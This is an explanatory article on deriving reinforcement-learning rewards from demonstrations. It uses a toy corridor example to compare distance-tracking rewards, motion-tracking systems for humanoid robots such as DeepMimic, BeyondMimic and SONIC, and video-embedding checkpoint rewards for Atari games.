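# Rewards from demonstrations: distance to a demonstration and distribution matching

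## What does a demonstration supply when reward is sparse or absent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that controls a robot, a game character or some other system) improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more reward over time. This works only if someone has written a reward and the agent encounters it often enough to learn from it. Many tasks don't meet both conditions. A reward is sparse if it is zero almost everywhere, as when a robot gets 1 for a finished assembly and 0 for every step before it. It is absent if nobody has written one, usually because the goal is hard to put into a formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots and other physical systems, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup,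 which a person can show in a second but would struggle to specify.

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a person, a planning program or another trained agent doing the task. The recording may or may not include the actions taken. When the task's own reward is sparse or absent, a demonstration can provide the basis for one in two ways. An engineer can hand-write a reward for staying close to the demonstrated trajectory, or an algorithm can derive a reward from the difference between the agent's overall pattern of behaviour and the demonstrator's.

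### A corridor with a key and a box

An agent starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. A key lies in cell 0 and a locked box stands in cell 4. At each step the agent moves left, stays put or moves right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It picks up the key when it enters cell 0, and it opens the box if it enters cell 4 with the key. The task reward, which defines success, is 1 the first time the agent opens the box and 0 otherwise.

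Four walks through the corridor are enough to show where rewards built from a demonstration differ. Each walk has eight moves, or nine steps counting the starting cell.

| Walk | Cell at each step | What happens | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | Key at step 3, box open at step 7 | 1 |
| Late | 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | Key at step 4, box open at step 8 | 1 |
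| Reversed | 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | At the box in step 3 without the key, key at step 7 | 0 |
| Still | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Nothing | 0 |

In Late, the agent waits one step and then follows the demonstrated walk. In Reversed, it follows that walk backwards. The environment tracks the key, but the recording contains only the agent's cell at each step, so only the order of the cells hints that the trip to cell 0 had a purpose.

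### Policies, returns and occupancy

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a rule for how likely each next state is given the present state and action, and a reward R(s, a). In the corridor, the full state has to include the key and whether the box is already open, because the same move into cell 4 gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on them. The recorded state contains less information than the full state. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In practice, it is usually a neural network.

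The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward six steps away is multiplied by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Both walks succeed, but Late opens the box one move after Demonstration, so its discounted return is 0.9 times Demonstration's.

One more object is needed, and it carries much of the theory. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call it the policy's statistical "footprint" and define it as

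ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

where the factor 1 − γ makes the whole add up to 1. The expected return is then the average of R(s, a) under ρ, divided by 1 − γ. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under any reward that depends on state and action, including a reward that nobody has managed to write. This is why it makes sense to imitate an occupancy measure at all. The correspondence also runs the other way: each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a known result on which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built their method.

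For a single recorded walk, a cruder, undiscounted version is the share of steps spent in each state, regardless of order. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a "bag of states". Demonstration spends one step in cell 0, two in cell 1, three in cell 2, two in cell 3 and one in cell 4. Late and Reversed have the same counts. The guarantee about equal returns does not apply here because the task reward depends on the key, which the recorded state omits.

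### Why random exploration rarely finds the reward

Suppose an untrained agent picks left, stay or right with equal probability. Over eight moves there are 3⁸ = 6,561 equally likely action sequences, of which 64, about 1 in 103, fetch the key and then open the box. In all other episodes the return is 0, whether the agent stood still or carried the key to within one cell of the box. A learning algorithm that receives only zeros cannot use them to rank the actions.

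One success in 103 attempts is tolerable, but the odds get much worse in a longer corridor. If the corridor has 21 cells and the agent starts in the middle with exactly the 30 moves of the shortest solution, only one of the 3³⁰ possible action sequences succeeds, or roughly one in 200 trillion. Salimans and Chen (2018) argue in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that when a reward requires N particular actions in a row, the probabilities multiply, so the expected search time grows exponentially in N. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their real case, a player must get down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder to reach the first key. Random play manages this about once in half a million steps.

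In the corridor, a wrong move only wastes time, so with no time limit the random agent in the 21-cell version would succeed after 1,095 moves on average. The number of moves needed grows exponentially with the distance to the reward when each attempt has a short time limit or a mistake ends the attempt. In Salimans and Chen's toy problem, the "blind cliff walk", one of two actions leads to the next state, the other drops the agent off the cliff and back to the start, and the only reward is at the end of N states. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps, about a million for N = 20. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) reaches the same scaling with a chain of states in which any wrong action ends the episode.

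A small reward in the wrong place can be worse than no reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a chain much like the corridor, with left, stay and right moves and a wall at each end. The last state gives a reward of 1 and the first state, next to the start, gives 0.001, so an agent that follows reward alone settles for the smaller reward.

A demonstration shortens the search because it is one of the rare sequences of actions that succeed. Salimans and Chen used this without turning the demonstration into a reward. They started each training episode from a state near the end of one recorded game, where a few actions are enough to succeed, and moved the starting point back as the agent improved. On the cliff walk, this reduced the search time from exponential to quadratic in N. On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored 74,500, slightly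 above the demonstration's 71,500. The technique requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, and a physical robot cannot be reset this way. The agent also still learns by maximising the task reward, so the technique helps when that reward is sparse but not when it is absent.

### Copying the actions

The most direct way to use a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which needs neither a reward nor interaction with the environment. It is supervised learning on recorded pairs of state and action. The algorithm fits the policy that gives the demonstrator's actions the highest probability, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over the pairs. This requires a record of the actions, which many demonstrations lack. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts guiding a robot's arm by hand, which records joint angles and the torques that produced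 them, with filming a video, which records only states. Even recorded actions may be useless to a robot with a different body. For example, a robot with a low top speed cannot learn to follow a fast one by copying its commands.

The corridor also shows what happens when the recorded state omits information that the demonstrator used. Suppose the recording of Demonstration did include the moves. The demonstrator went left once and right once in each of cells 1, 2 and 3, so the best-fitting policy that depends on the cell alone goes left or right with equal probability in all three. It turns round correctly at either end, and over eight moves it opens the box with the key in 5 cases out of 64, about 8 per cent. Further training on this recording would not improve it. If the recorded state had also included the key and the box, each state would have had only one action, and the clone would have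 repeated the walk every time. Real recordings have similar gaps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes people teaching a simulated robot to open a drawer. The demonstrators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that depends only on the present observation cannot reproduce a pause of fixed length, so it mixes waiting with moving and drifts away from the demonstrated path at that point.

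The best-known weakness of cloning is drift. The policy learns from states the demonstrator visited, but its own mistakes can take it to states that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound: a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the policy makes 1 mistake on average along the demonstrator's path and up to 100 along its own, or one at every step. That is the worst case, and the actual error depends on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions the error need not grow with the length of the task,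 whereas Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct control problems in which it grows exponentially.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' own remedy, the demonstrator gives the right action for the states the learner actually reaches. A recording cannot supply these labels. A reward can partly replace them because it scores any state the agent reaches, and the agent can find out by trial which actions lead back to higher scores. Ho and Ermon similarly argue that a learned cost (a reward with the sign flipped) avoids the compounding errors of methods fitted one step at a time, because it ranks entire trajectories. However, the benefit seems to come from the trials at least as much as from the reward, since Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound also covers methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations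 and then never go back to the environment. Choosing a reward over cloning therefore also means interacting with the environment, which is easy in a simulator but slow or risky on a physical machine.

### Two ways to get the reward

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) surveys how researchers have used demonstrations. Some add the recorded steps to the agent's stored experience, and others penalise the policy for deviating from them. When the reward is sparse or unavailable, Mu and Su distinguish two ways to compute one from demonstrations.

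The first way is to define the reward directly. Given one or a few trajectories, a person designs a function that increases as the agent's state gets closer to a demonstrated state. The designer of this distance reward has to decide what "close" means, which is easy for cells in a corridor but much harder for a camera image or a humanoid body with dozens of joints. The designer also needs a correspondence rule to choose which demonstrated state to compare with the agent's current state, such as the one recorded at the same moment or the nearest one anywhere on the path. After making these choices, the designer can fix the reward before training starts, and one demonstration is enough to compute it.

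The second approach is to match distributions. The agent acts in the environment, an algorithm measures how far the agent's distribution of trajectories or visited states is from the demonstrator's, and the discrepancy becomes a reward used to improve the policy. Mu and Su identify this as the basis of most inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Nobody has to pair individual states by hand. But the discrepancy depends on how the agent currently behaves, so the reward usually changes as the agent does, and training alternates between estimating the reward and improving the policy. The amount of data also matters more, since nine steps from one walk provide little evidence of how a demonstrator's behaviour is distributed.

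Either scheme rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator, which is a proxy for opening the box. The two schemes also overlap. Mu and Su class PWIL as a distribution-matching method, but it also relies on distances between the agent's states and the demonstrator's. It uses an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, which is the sum of those distances when one distribution is moved onto the other in the way that keeps the total smallest. PWIL does not need to alternate between estimating the reward and training the agent.

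## How is a distance to a demonstration turned into a reward?

A distance reward has three parts: a distance, a correspondence rule and a function that converts distance into reward. If sₜ is the agent's state at step t and ŝ is the demonstrated state that the correspondence rule selects for that step, the reward is

rₜ = f(d(sₜ, ŝ))

where d measures how far apart two states are and f is the conversion. One poor choice among the three can be enough to make the wrong behaviour earn the most.

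In the corridor, the distance is the number of cells between the agent and the demonstrated position. A body's state includes joint angles, speeds and positions, so the designer must decide how many centimetres of error in a hand count as much as ten degrees of error in a knee. Anything the distance leaves out, such as the key in the corridor, does not affect the reward.

### Choosing the demonstrated state

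One correspondence rule compares the agent with the nearest demonstrated state. The demonstrated walk passes through all five cells, so the agent is always in a demonstrated cell. All four walks therefore have distance 0 at every step, and Still earns as much as Demonstration. The rule helps an agent that has left the path, because every step back towards it reduces the distance, but on the path it gives no signal, even about which way to go. Adding the agent's last move to the recorded state would partly fix this. Still would no longer match, since the demonstrator never stood still, but Reversed would keep a distance of 0 because every move in it occurs somewhere in the demonstrated walk.

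A second rule, clock matching, compares step t of the agent's walk with step t of the demonstration. Late is one cell away at each of the eight steps after the start, for a total distance of 8. Still is at distances 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, which also add up to 8. Reversed has a total of 16. Clock matching therefore penalizes the wrong direction, but it gives the same score to Late, which completes the task, and Still, which does nothing.

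It also encourages a bad way of catching up. Suppose the agent has waited one step, as in Late, and has just reached cell 1 while the recording is already at cell 0. If it continues to the key, it stays one step behind for the rest of the episode. If it waits in cell 1, the recording returns to that cell on the next step, and the two match exactly from then on. This walk, Catch-up, visits cells 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. Its total distance is only 2, but it arrives at the box without the key.

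Under a third rule, the agent aims for one checkpoint at a time and moves on to the next only after reaching it. The checkpoints can be recorded states or, in some methods, frames of a video. If every recorded cell after the start is a checkpoint worth 1, Demonstration earns 8 and Late earns 7, because Late runs out of time before the last one. Reversed earns 4, Catch-up 1 and Still 0. The agent's state must include which checkpoint comes next. If the agent can't reach a checkpoint, it can't earn any of the reward after it.

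### Converting distance into reward

The simplest conversion is the negative distance, f(d) = −d. Moving one unit closer raises the reward by the same amount at any distance, so an agent far from the demonstration still gets a clear signal. However, the reward is never positive. If the agent can end the episode early, for example by falling over, doing so stops the negative rewards from accumulating and may be the best option it can find.

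An exponential such as exp(−d) or exp(−d²/σ²) avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1, so staying in the episode never lowers the return. However, the signal is weak at long range. With exp(−d), moving from one cell away to the exact position adds 0.63 to the reward, while moving from ten cells away to nine adds 0.00008. The scale σ sets how quickly the signal fades with distance. A threshold reward is 1 within some distance and 0 beyond it, so an agent that starts far away faces a sparse reward again.

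The table adds up the rewards over all nine steps without discounting.

| Walk | Opens the box | Nearest cell, total distance | Clock, total distance | Clock, exp(−d) | Clock, exp(−d²/4) | Clock, 1 if within one cell | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Yes | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Late | Yes | 0 | 8 | 3.94 | 7.23 | 9 | 7 |
| Catch-up | No | 0 | 2 | 7.74 | 8.56 | 9 | 1 |
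| Still | No | 0 | 8 | 4.74 | 6.85 | 7 | 0 |
| Reversed | No | 0 | 16 | 3.58 | 4.51 | 3 | 4 |

With exp(−d), standing still earns a higher return than a correct walk that starts one step late. Changing the scale doesn't help. If x is the reward at a distance of one cell, Still's return minus Late's is 2(1 − x)², which is positive for every x below 1. The two walks have the same total distance, but Still alternates between perfect matches and larger errors, and exp(−d) gives a higher total for that than for steady small errors. If the distance is squared, small errors barely reduce the reward, because exp(−d²/σ²) is nearly flat close to zero. Late then scores higher than Still once σ exceeds about 1.3 cells. Catch-up still scores higher than Late, and only the threshold makes them equal. Among these rewards, only the checkpoint rule scores both successful walks above all the others.

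The Demonstration walk has the highest return, or ties for it, in every column. An agent that could try every walk and match the recording exactly would therefore do well with any of the clock rewards. The ranking of the other walks matters because a learning agent starts with poor behaviour and improves in small steps, and because a real body may never match the recording exactly.

### DeepMimic

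Many later motion trackers follow the design of *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a computer animation paper that trained simulated characters to reproduce clips of human motion such as walks, cartwheels and backflips, mostly a few seconds long. The clips contain poses but no actions, so behaviour cloning was not an option. Thirty times a second, the policy takes the character's state as input and outputs target angles for the joints, and a simple controller at each joint converts its target into a torque.

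The imitation reward at each step is a weighted sum of four exponentials. Each has the form exp(−k × sum of squared errors), where a larger k makes the term fall faster as the errors grow.

| Term | What it compares | Weight | k | Single error that halves the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Joint orientations | 0.65 | 2 | 34 degrees in one joint |
| Velocity | Angular velocities of the joints | 0.10 | 0.1 | 2.6 radians per second in one joint |
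| End-effector | Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 | 13 cm in one hand or foot |
| Centre of mass | Position of the body's centre of mass | 0.10 | 10 | 26 cm |

The last column follows from the formula and shows the exchange rates that the designers set by hand. The reward is at most 1 per step.

The correspondence rule matches the character to the clip by time. Peng and colleagues add to the character's state a phase variable that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, and restarts for cyclic motions such as walking. The reward compares the character with the pose recorded at that phase. Without the phase, the policy would lack information about which part of the motion to perform. The cloned policy in the corridor had the same problem when its only input was its current cell, so it chose between left and right at random.

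The exponentials are almost flat far from the clip, so the agent learns little there. Two training devices keep it close to the clip. The first, reference state initialisation, starts each episode at a random point in the clip, with the character in the recorded pose. If a backflip always starts from standing, the character has to jump before it can discover that a full rotation in the air earns high rewards, and until it can land, jumping earns less than staying on the ground. If some episodes start in mid-air, it encounters the rotation and the landing from the beginning of training. Salimans and Chen's restarts in Montezuma's Revenge worked similarly, but without an imitation reward.

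The other device, early termination, ends the episode when a part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns nothing for the remaining time. This works as a penalty only because the reward is positive. If the reward were a negative distance, falling would spare the character further losses. Early termination also keeps the training data from being dominated by a character struggling on the ground, where it rarely manages to return to the motion in the clip.

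Peng and colleagues removed the devices one at a time. They tested every policy from a fixed starting state without early termination. The table gives the average return as a fraction of the maximum.

| Devices used in training | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.980 |
| Early termination only | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.981 |
| Initialisation only | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.974 |

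Early termination makes the larger difference in these numbers. Without it, the character may fall over and imitate the motion while lying on the ground. This can still earn reward, partly because the pose and velocity terms have three quarters of the weight and compare joints rather than the body's position in the world. Walking needs neither technique. Most of the results come from a single training run per policy, so the difference of 0.01 on the spinkick means little.

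The backflip scores are misleading, however. The policy trained without reference state initialisation scored 0.730, against 0.791 for the policy trained with both devices, but it never learned to flip. Peng and colleagues found the failure by looking at the motion: the policy made a small hop backwards and stayed upright. Like Catch-up in the corridor, it matched most of the recording but omitted the essential part. A high return under a distance reward is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned the skill.

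The same happens when the motion has a goal beyond the movement itself. Peng and colleagues trained a character to throw a ball at a randomly placed target while imitating a baseball pitch. It hit the target in 5 per cent of trials with the imitation reward alone, and in 75 per cent with an added reward for hitting the target. For a spinning kick at a target, the figures were 19 and 99 per cent. The target reward alone gave 93 per cent on the throwing task, but the character ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. In the throwing task, the demonstration mainly determined how the character did the task.

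When the body changes, training a new policy with a distance reward works clearly better than copying the old policy. Peng and colleagues copied the recorded joint rotations onto a model of the Atlas robot, which weighs 170 kg, compared with 45 kg for the humanoid. The humanoid's trained policies failed completely on Atlas, with a return of 0.014 for the backflip. New policies trained on Atlas used the same clips as the target motion and learned the torques for the new body by trial and error. They reached returns of 0.630 for the backflip and 0.846 for running.

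Learning a typical skill took about 60 million steps, or roughly 23 days of simulated time, which took two days to run on an eight-core machine. Each policy usually learned one clip. To combine several, Peng and colleagues computed the reward for each clip and used the highest. This selects the nearest clip, while the clock still determines which frame of that clip to match. The method worked for five clips of walking and turning. With very different motions, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them.

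### Motion tracking in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers were using the same kind of reward to train controllers for physical humanoid robots. Training still takes place in simulation, with random changes to friction, mass distribution and other properties so that the policy tolerates differences between the simulation and the real robot. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, on recordings about three minutes long. The reward has four equally weighted exponential terms, for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. Three penalties discourage jerky actions, joint positions near their limits and collisions between parts of the body.

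Liao and colleagues also changed how the distance is measured. A robot that gets pushed or slips will drift away from the recorded path across the floor, and a reward based on absolute positions would then pull every limb towards a place the robot can't reach quickly. They therefore move the reference to the robot's position on the floor and turn it to face the same way before comparing the limbs. The height still comes from the recording, so crouching or falling counts as an error. Each moment of the robot's motion is still compared with the same moment in the recording.

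Starting episodes at random points becomes inefficient in a long recording, because most of it is easy. Liao and colleagues divide the recording into one-second bins and start more episodes in or just before the bins where the policy has recently failed, since the mistake usually comes shortly before the fall. They keep some uniform sampling so that the policy doesn't forget the easy parts. Three long sequences took 8,000 to 10,000 training iterations to learn with this change, whereas all three still failed after 30,000 iterations without it, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing move. For two short clips the change only saved time. A footballer's goal celebration, for example, took 1,500 iterations instead of 3,000.

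In simulation, the policies completed all 25 long recordings that Liao and colleagues selected. On the real robot, they performed shorter segments, including two cartwheels in a row, sprints and jumps with a full turn. Liao and colleagues give no success rate for these segments but report occasional failures when the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scaled this approach up at NVIDIA. It trained a single policy with up to 42 million parameters on 611 hours of motion capture, or more than 100 million frames. The largest training run used 128 graphics processors for about a week. The policy receives the upcoming frames of the motion it should follow, so it can track recordings that were not in its training data, whereas a DeepMimic policy is limited to the clip it trained on.

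The reward is similar to those used in animation in 2018. It has five penalties and seven exponential tracking terms, the largest of which is for the positions of the head, wrists and ankles. The term for the position of the root (the pelvis) divides the squared error by 0.3², which corresponds to a k of about 11, close to the 10 used in DeepMimic's centre-of-mass term.

| Test motions | SONIC | BeyondMimic | Any2Track |
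|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of motion absent from SONIC's training data | 98.5% | 82.0% | 61.6% |
| New performances of familiar kinds | 99.2% | 85.4% | 69.4% |
| PHUMA, an outside collection | 97.2% | 73.8% | 78.5% |

The table gives success rates in simulation. Any2Track is another recent tracker, and Luo and colleagues retrained BeyondMimic to handle many motions at once. They caution that the systems learned from different data, so the results reflect both method and scale. An attempt succeeds if the heights of the pelvis, hands and feet stay within 25 cm of the reference. This mainly rules out falls and is a weak test of precision or drift across the floor. On the real G1, the policy succeeded on 123 of 124 motions with one attempt each. The average position error was 26 mm over the whole body but 54 mm at the feet.

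Luo and colleagues attribute the gains from scale to the reward, which gives the policy an explicit target in every frame, however varied the data become. They contrast it with adversarial motion priors, which replace the hand-designed distance with a trained discriminator. According to earlier work they cite, these priors tend to cover only part of a large collection of motions. They also compared their tracker with OpenHomie, a controller trained on hand-designed rewards to walk at a commanded speed. At commands of up to 5 metres per second, the tracker stayed up in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. Much of that gap comes from high speeds. At commands of up to 2 metres per second, OpenHomie stayed up in 95 per cent of runs in its best training configuration.

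Even a good tracker needs a source of target motions. Luo and colleagues connected theirs to a model that turns camera images and instructions into motion targets, and trained that model on 200 to 3,900 remotely controlled demonstrations per task. The robot thus learned how to move from the tracking reward, and which motions a task required from the remotely controlled demonstrations. It put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 attempts and threw a can into a pedal bin in 6 of 10.

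Later work has adapted the formula to new uses. *MimicAll* (2026) trains one tracker for several humanoid bodies, and *SceneBot* (2026) adds a reward for making contact with the surroundings when the reference does. Both use the same scales as SONIC, 0.3 for position and 0.4 for orientation. *Transformer Transformer* (2026), which designs a robot's body to suit a given motion, also exponentiates the negative tracking error, and it ends an episode when the position error exceeds 50 cm for robot arms or 80 cm for four-legged robots. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) compares design choices on the G1 and reports that tracking improved when the policy received the reference's joint velocities as an input. The study varied one choice at a time on one robot, so the result may not carry over to other designs.

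Early termination has its own drawbacks. A robot can't learn to get up after a fall if every fall ends the episode. In *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), episodes that began with the robot on the ground ended after one step under the usual termination rule. When the researchers allowed three seconds before termination but left out other parts of their design, the robot survived for those three seconds without standing up. With the full design, which includes rewards for pelvis height and orientation, the robot learned both recovery and tracking, but this took about 16,000 iterations, compared with 2,500 for tracking alone.

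Termination can also distort measurements. If a test stops when the robot falls early, the average error covers only the opening of the motion, which is usually the easiest part. *HIGenNTO* (2026) therefore plays every reference to the end in its evaluation, even after the robot has failed. Error figures from tests that stop at a fall need to be read together with the success rate.

### Weights, timing and impossible references

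Motion tracking doesn't need a new reward for each motion, since one reward covers dancing, crawling and kicking. Luo and colleagues describe this as learning "without manual reward engineering", but someone still chose the weights of the reward's twelve terms and the scales of its seven tracking terms. Later trackers use similar values, which suggests that designers often reuse settings that worked before. This saves effort when the new robot resembles the old one. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, removing the reward for the pelvis's height left the robot able to track part of the motion but not to recover from falls, and removing the orientation reward made training collapse after about 5,000 iterations. When the robot also has a task, another weight sets how much imitation counts relative to that task. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and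 colleagues, 2025) objects that tuning this weight by hand is slow and doesn't guarantee good performance on the task.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that strict timing is a limitation of their method. Their phase variable advances at a fixed rate, so a character that stumbles can't take an extra half-second to recover without falling behind the clip. Liao and colleagues move the reference to the robot's position, which allows for errors in space but not in time. Strict timing is part of the task in a dance, but it makes much less sense for opening a drawer, where a demonstrator may have paused for no reason. Wen and colleagues also note that tracking works poorly when demonstrations are unstructured or misaligned with the task. Methods that align two trajectories before comparing them can allow differences in timing while preserving the order of events.

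Finally, the agent's body may be unable to follow the reference. Suppose the corridor agent can move only on every other step, starting with the first. It would need eleven moves to fetch the key and open the box, but it has only eight. With clock matching and exp(−d), it gets its best return, 6.47, by shuffling between cells 1 and 3 without reaching either end. Any walk that fetches the key earns at most 4.42. The distance reward leads the slow agent to a smaller version of the demonstrated walk, although a slower version would have been more useful.

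Roboticists deal with this before training by retargeting, adjusting recorded human motion to the robot's proportions and joints. The quality of this step affects how much the tracker can learn. *Human2Humanoid* (2026), a retargeting method for the G1, includes a term that keeps the hands and feet consistent between the two bodies. The tracking success rate was 92.8 per cent with this term and 85.7 per cent without it. Some motions can't be adapted. Luo and colleagues started with about 700 hours of recordings and removed roughly an eighth, including stair climbing and sitting, because the robot could not perform them in the training environment. Their tracker still failed on a crawl that exceeded the robot's range of movement and on sitting cross-legged on the floor.

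## How can distance be measured when the demonstration is only a video?

A designer can compare two poses from motion-capture clips joint by joint, because the clips record joint positions. A video records only pixel colours, and differences in colour mostly reflect things that don't matter to the task. Suppose a camera films the corridor from above, with 100 pixels for each of the five cells and a 10-pixel icon that lights up when the agent has the key. Moving to the next cell changes at most 200 pixels, and picking up the key changes 10. A lighter floor changes almost every pixel, even if the agent is in the same cell. Pixel distance therefore puts an agent in the wrong cell closer to the demonstration than an agent in the right cell on a lighter floor.

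Real videos can differ from the agent's own observations in several ways. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained agents on recordings whose size, resolution and colours didn't match the Atari simulator's, and which had text and avatars laid over the game. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) had a robot arm imitate a film of a person pouring a drink. The robot poured orange beads instead, and its camera filmed the scene from another angle.

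Features from a standard image-recognition network are not enough on their own to measure distance to a video demonstration. Sermanet and colleagues used such features to match each frame of one pouring video to the most similar frame of another. The matches were off by 29.8 per cent of the segment's length on average, slightly worse than the 28.1 per cent for random matches. Learning to name objects rarely requires a network to distinguish a full cup from an empty one.

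### Learning from the order of frames

The usual solution is to train an embedding, a new network that converts each image into a vector (a list of numbers), and to measure distances between the vectors. Training requires some signal about which images show the same stage of the task, and the order of frames in a video provides one without labels.

Aytar and colleagues trained their embedding φ on two prediction tasks. In temporal distance classification, the network receives two frames v and w from the same video and has to predict how far apart they are: 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames. A small second network takes φ(v) and φ(w) and gives each of the six intervals a probability ŷⱼ. The loss is

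L = −Σⱼ yⱼ log ŷⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct interval and 0 for the others, so training raises the probability of the correct answer. A video's colour scheme is the same in both frames and reveals nothing about the gap between them, whereas the player's position and inventory do. One network also has to handle every video, which pushes it towards features that the videos share.

Cross-modal temporal distance classification works the same way, except that it pairs a frame with a snippet of the soundtrack. The final loss is a weighted sum of the losses from the two tasks. Atari games make sounds when the player jumps, scores or picks something up, so the cross-modal task makes the embedding more sensitive to such events. In Aytar and colleagues' visualisations, the embeddings trained with sound respond more strongly to the key and its place in the inventory. The simulator gives the agent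 no sound, so the soundtrack is used only to train the embedding. The training data for each game were three videos of three to ten minutes, with no record of the players' actions and no images from the simulator.

Aytar and colleagues compared embeddings by matching frames from one video to another and back. They took a frame in the first video, found the nearest frame in the second, and then found the frame in the first video nearest to that one. A frame is cycle-consistent if this round trip ends on the starting frame or one next to it. A stricter version passes through two other videos before returning, and the trip has to succeed in both orders.

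| Distance measured in | Cycle-consistent, two videos | Cycle-consistent, three videos |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 30.5% | 8.4% |
| Time-contrastive network, one camera | 32.2% | 15.9% |
| L³-Net (do picture and sound coincide?) | 27.3% | 10.9% |
| Temporal classification | 42.0% | 23.0% |
| Cross-modal classification | 41.7% | 23.6% |
| Both classifications | 44.2% | 27.5% |

Even with the combined embedding, more than half the frames fail the test. But the tolerance is a single frame, or about a fifteenth of a second, and a reward can work with much looser matches.

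### Checkpoints from one YouTube video

Aytar and colleagues turned the embedding into a reward by placing a checkpoint every 16 frames along a single video, or roughly one per second. They centred the vectors on zero and scaled them to length 1, so that the product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The agent receives

r = 0.5 if φ̄(agent's frame) · φ̄(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

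where φ̄ is the centred and scaled embedding. The order of the checkpoints is soft. After collecting checkpoint n, the agent can collect n + 1 or n + 2 but nothing further ahead. One checkpoint that the agent can't match therefore doesn't block the rest, though two in a row do. The policy network receives the distances to the next two checkpoints as an extra input, which tells it how far along the video it is. Because the reward has no clock, the agent could choose its own moment to jump over an enemy.

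Soft order can give a walk that turns back without the key as many checkpoints as one that opens the box. In the corridor, the walk Catch-up turns back in cell 1 without the key and collected one checkpoint under the strict rule. Under the soft rule, it can skip the checkpoint in cell 0, have its second step in cell 1 counted as the demonstrator's return journey, and collect seven of the eight checkpoints. Late, which opens the box, also collects seven. Catch-up can't do this if the image shows the key and the embedding reflects it, because cell 1 with the key then no longer matches cell 1 without it, so an embedding's response to the inventory matters a great deal in a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

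The next table gives game scores. DQfD is an earlier method that learns from demonstrations with recorded actions and rewards.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Checkpoint reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoint and game reward | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

The agents in the third row never received the game's points during training, so their results matter most for tasks without a reward. They still scored well above the average human in all three games. Without a demonstration, the same learning algorithm collected no rewards in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall! and only the first two in Private Eye. With checkpoints matched by pixels, it scored about 17,000 in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two games, so the embedding accounts for most of the result.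 The scores are averages over 200 episodes of the best policy in each game, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical performance.

Adding the game's points raised the score by 56 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge, 40 per cent in Pitfall! and less than 1 per cent in Private Eye. The players in the Private Eye videos all scored between 101,500 and 101,800 points, so an agent that follows one of them probably has little left to gain. For Montezuma's Revenge, Aytar and colleagues also trained agents on two other videos. All three agents cleared the first level, and the best one followed the video that looked least like the simulator.

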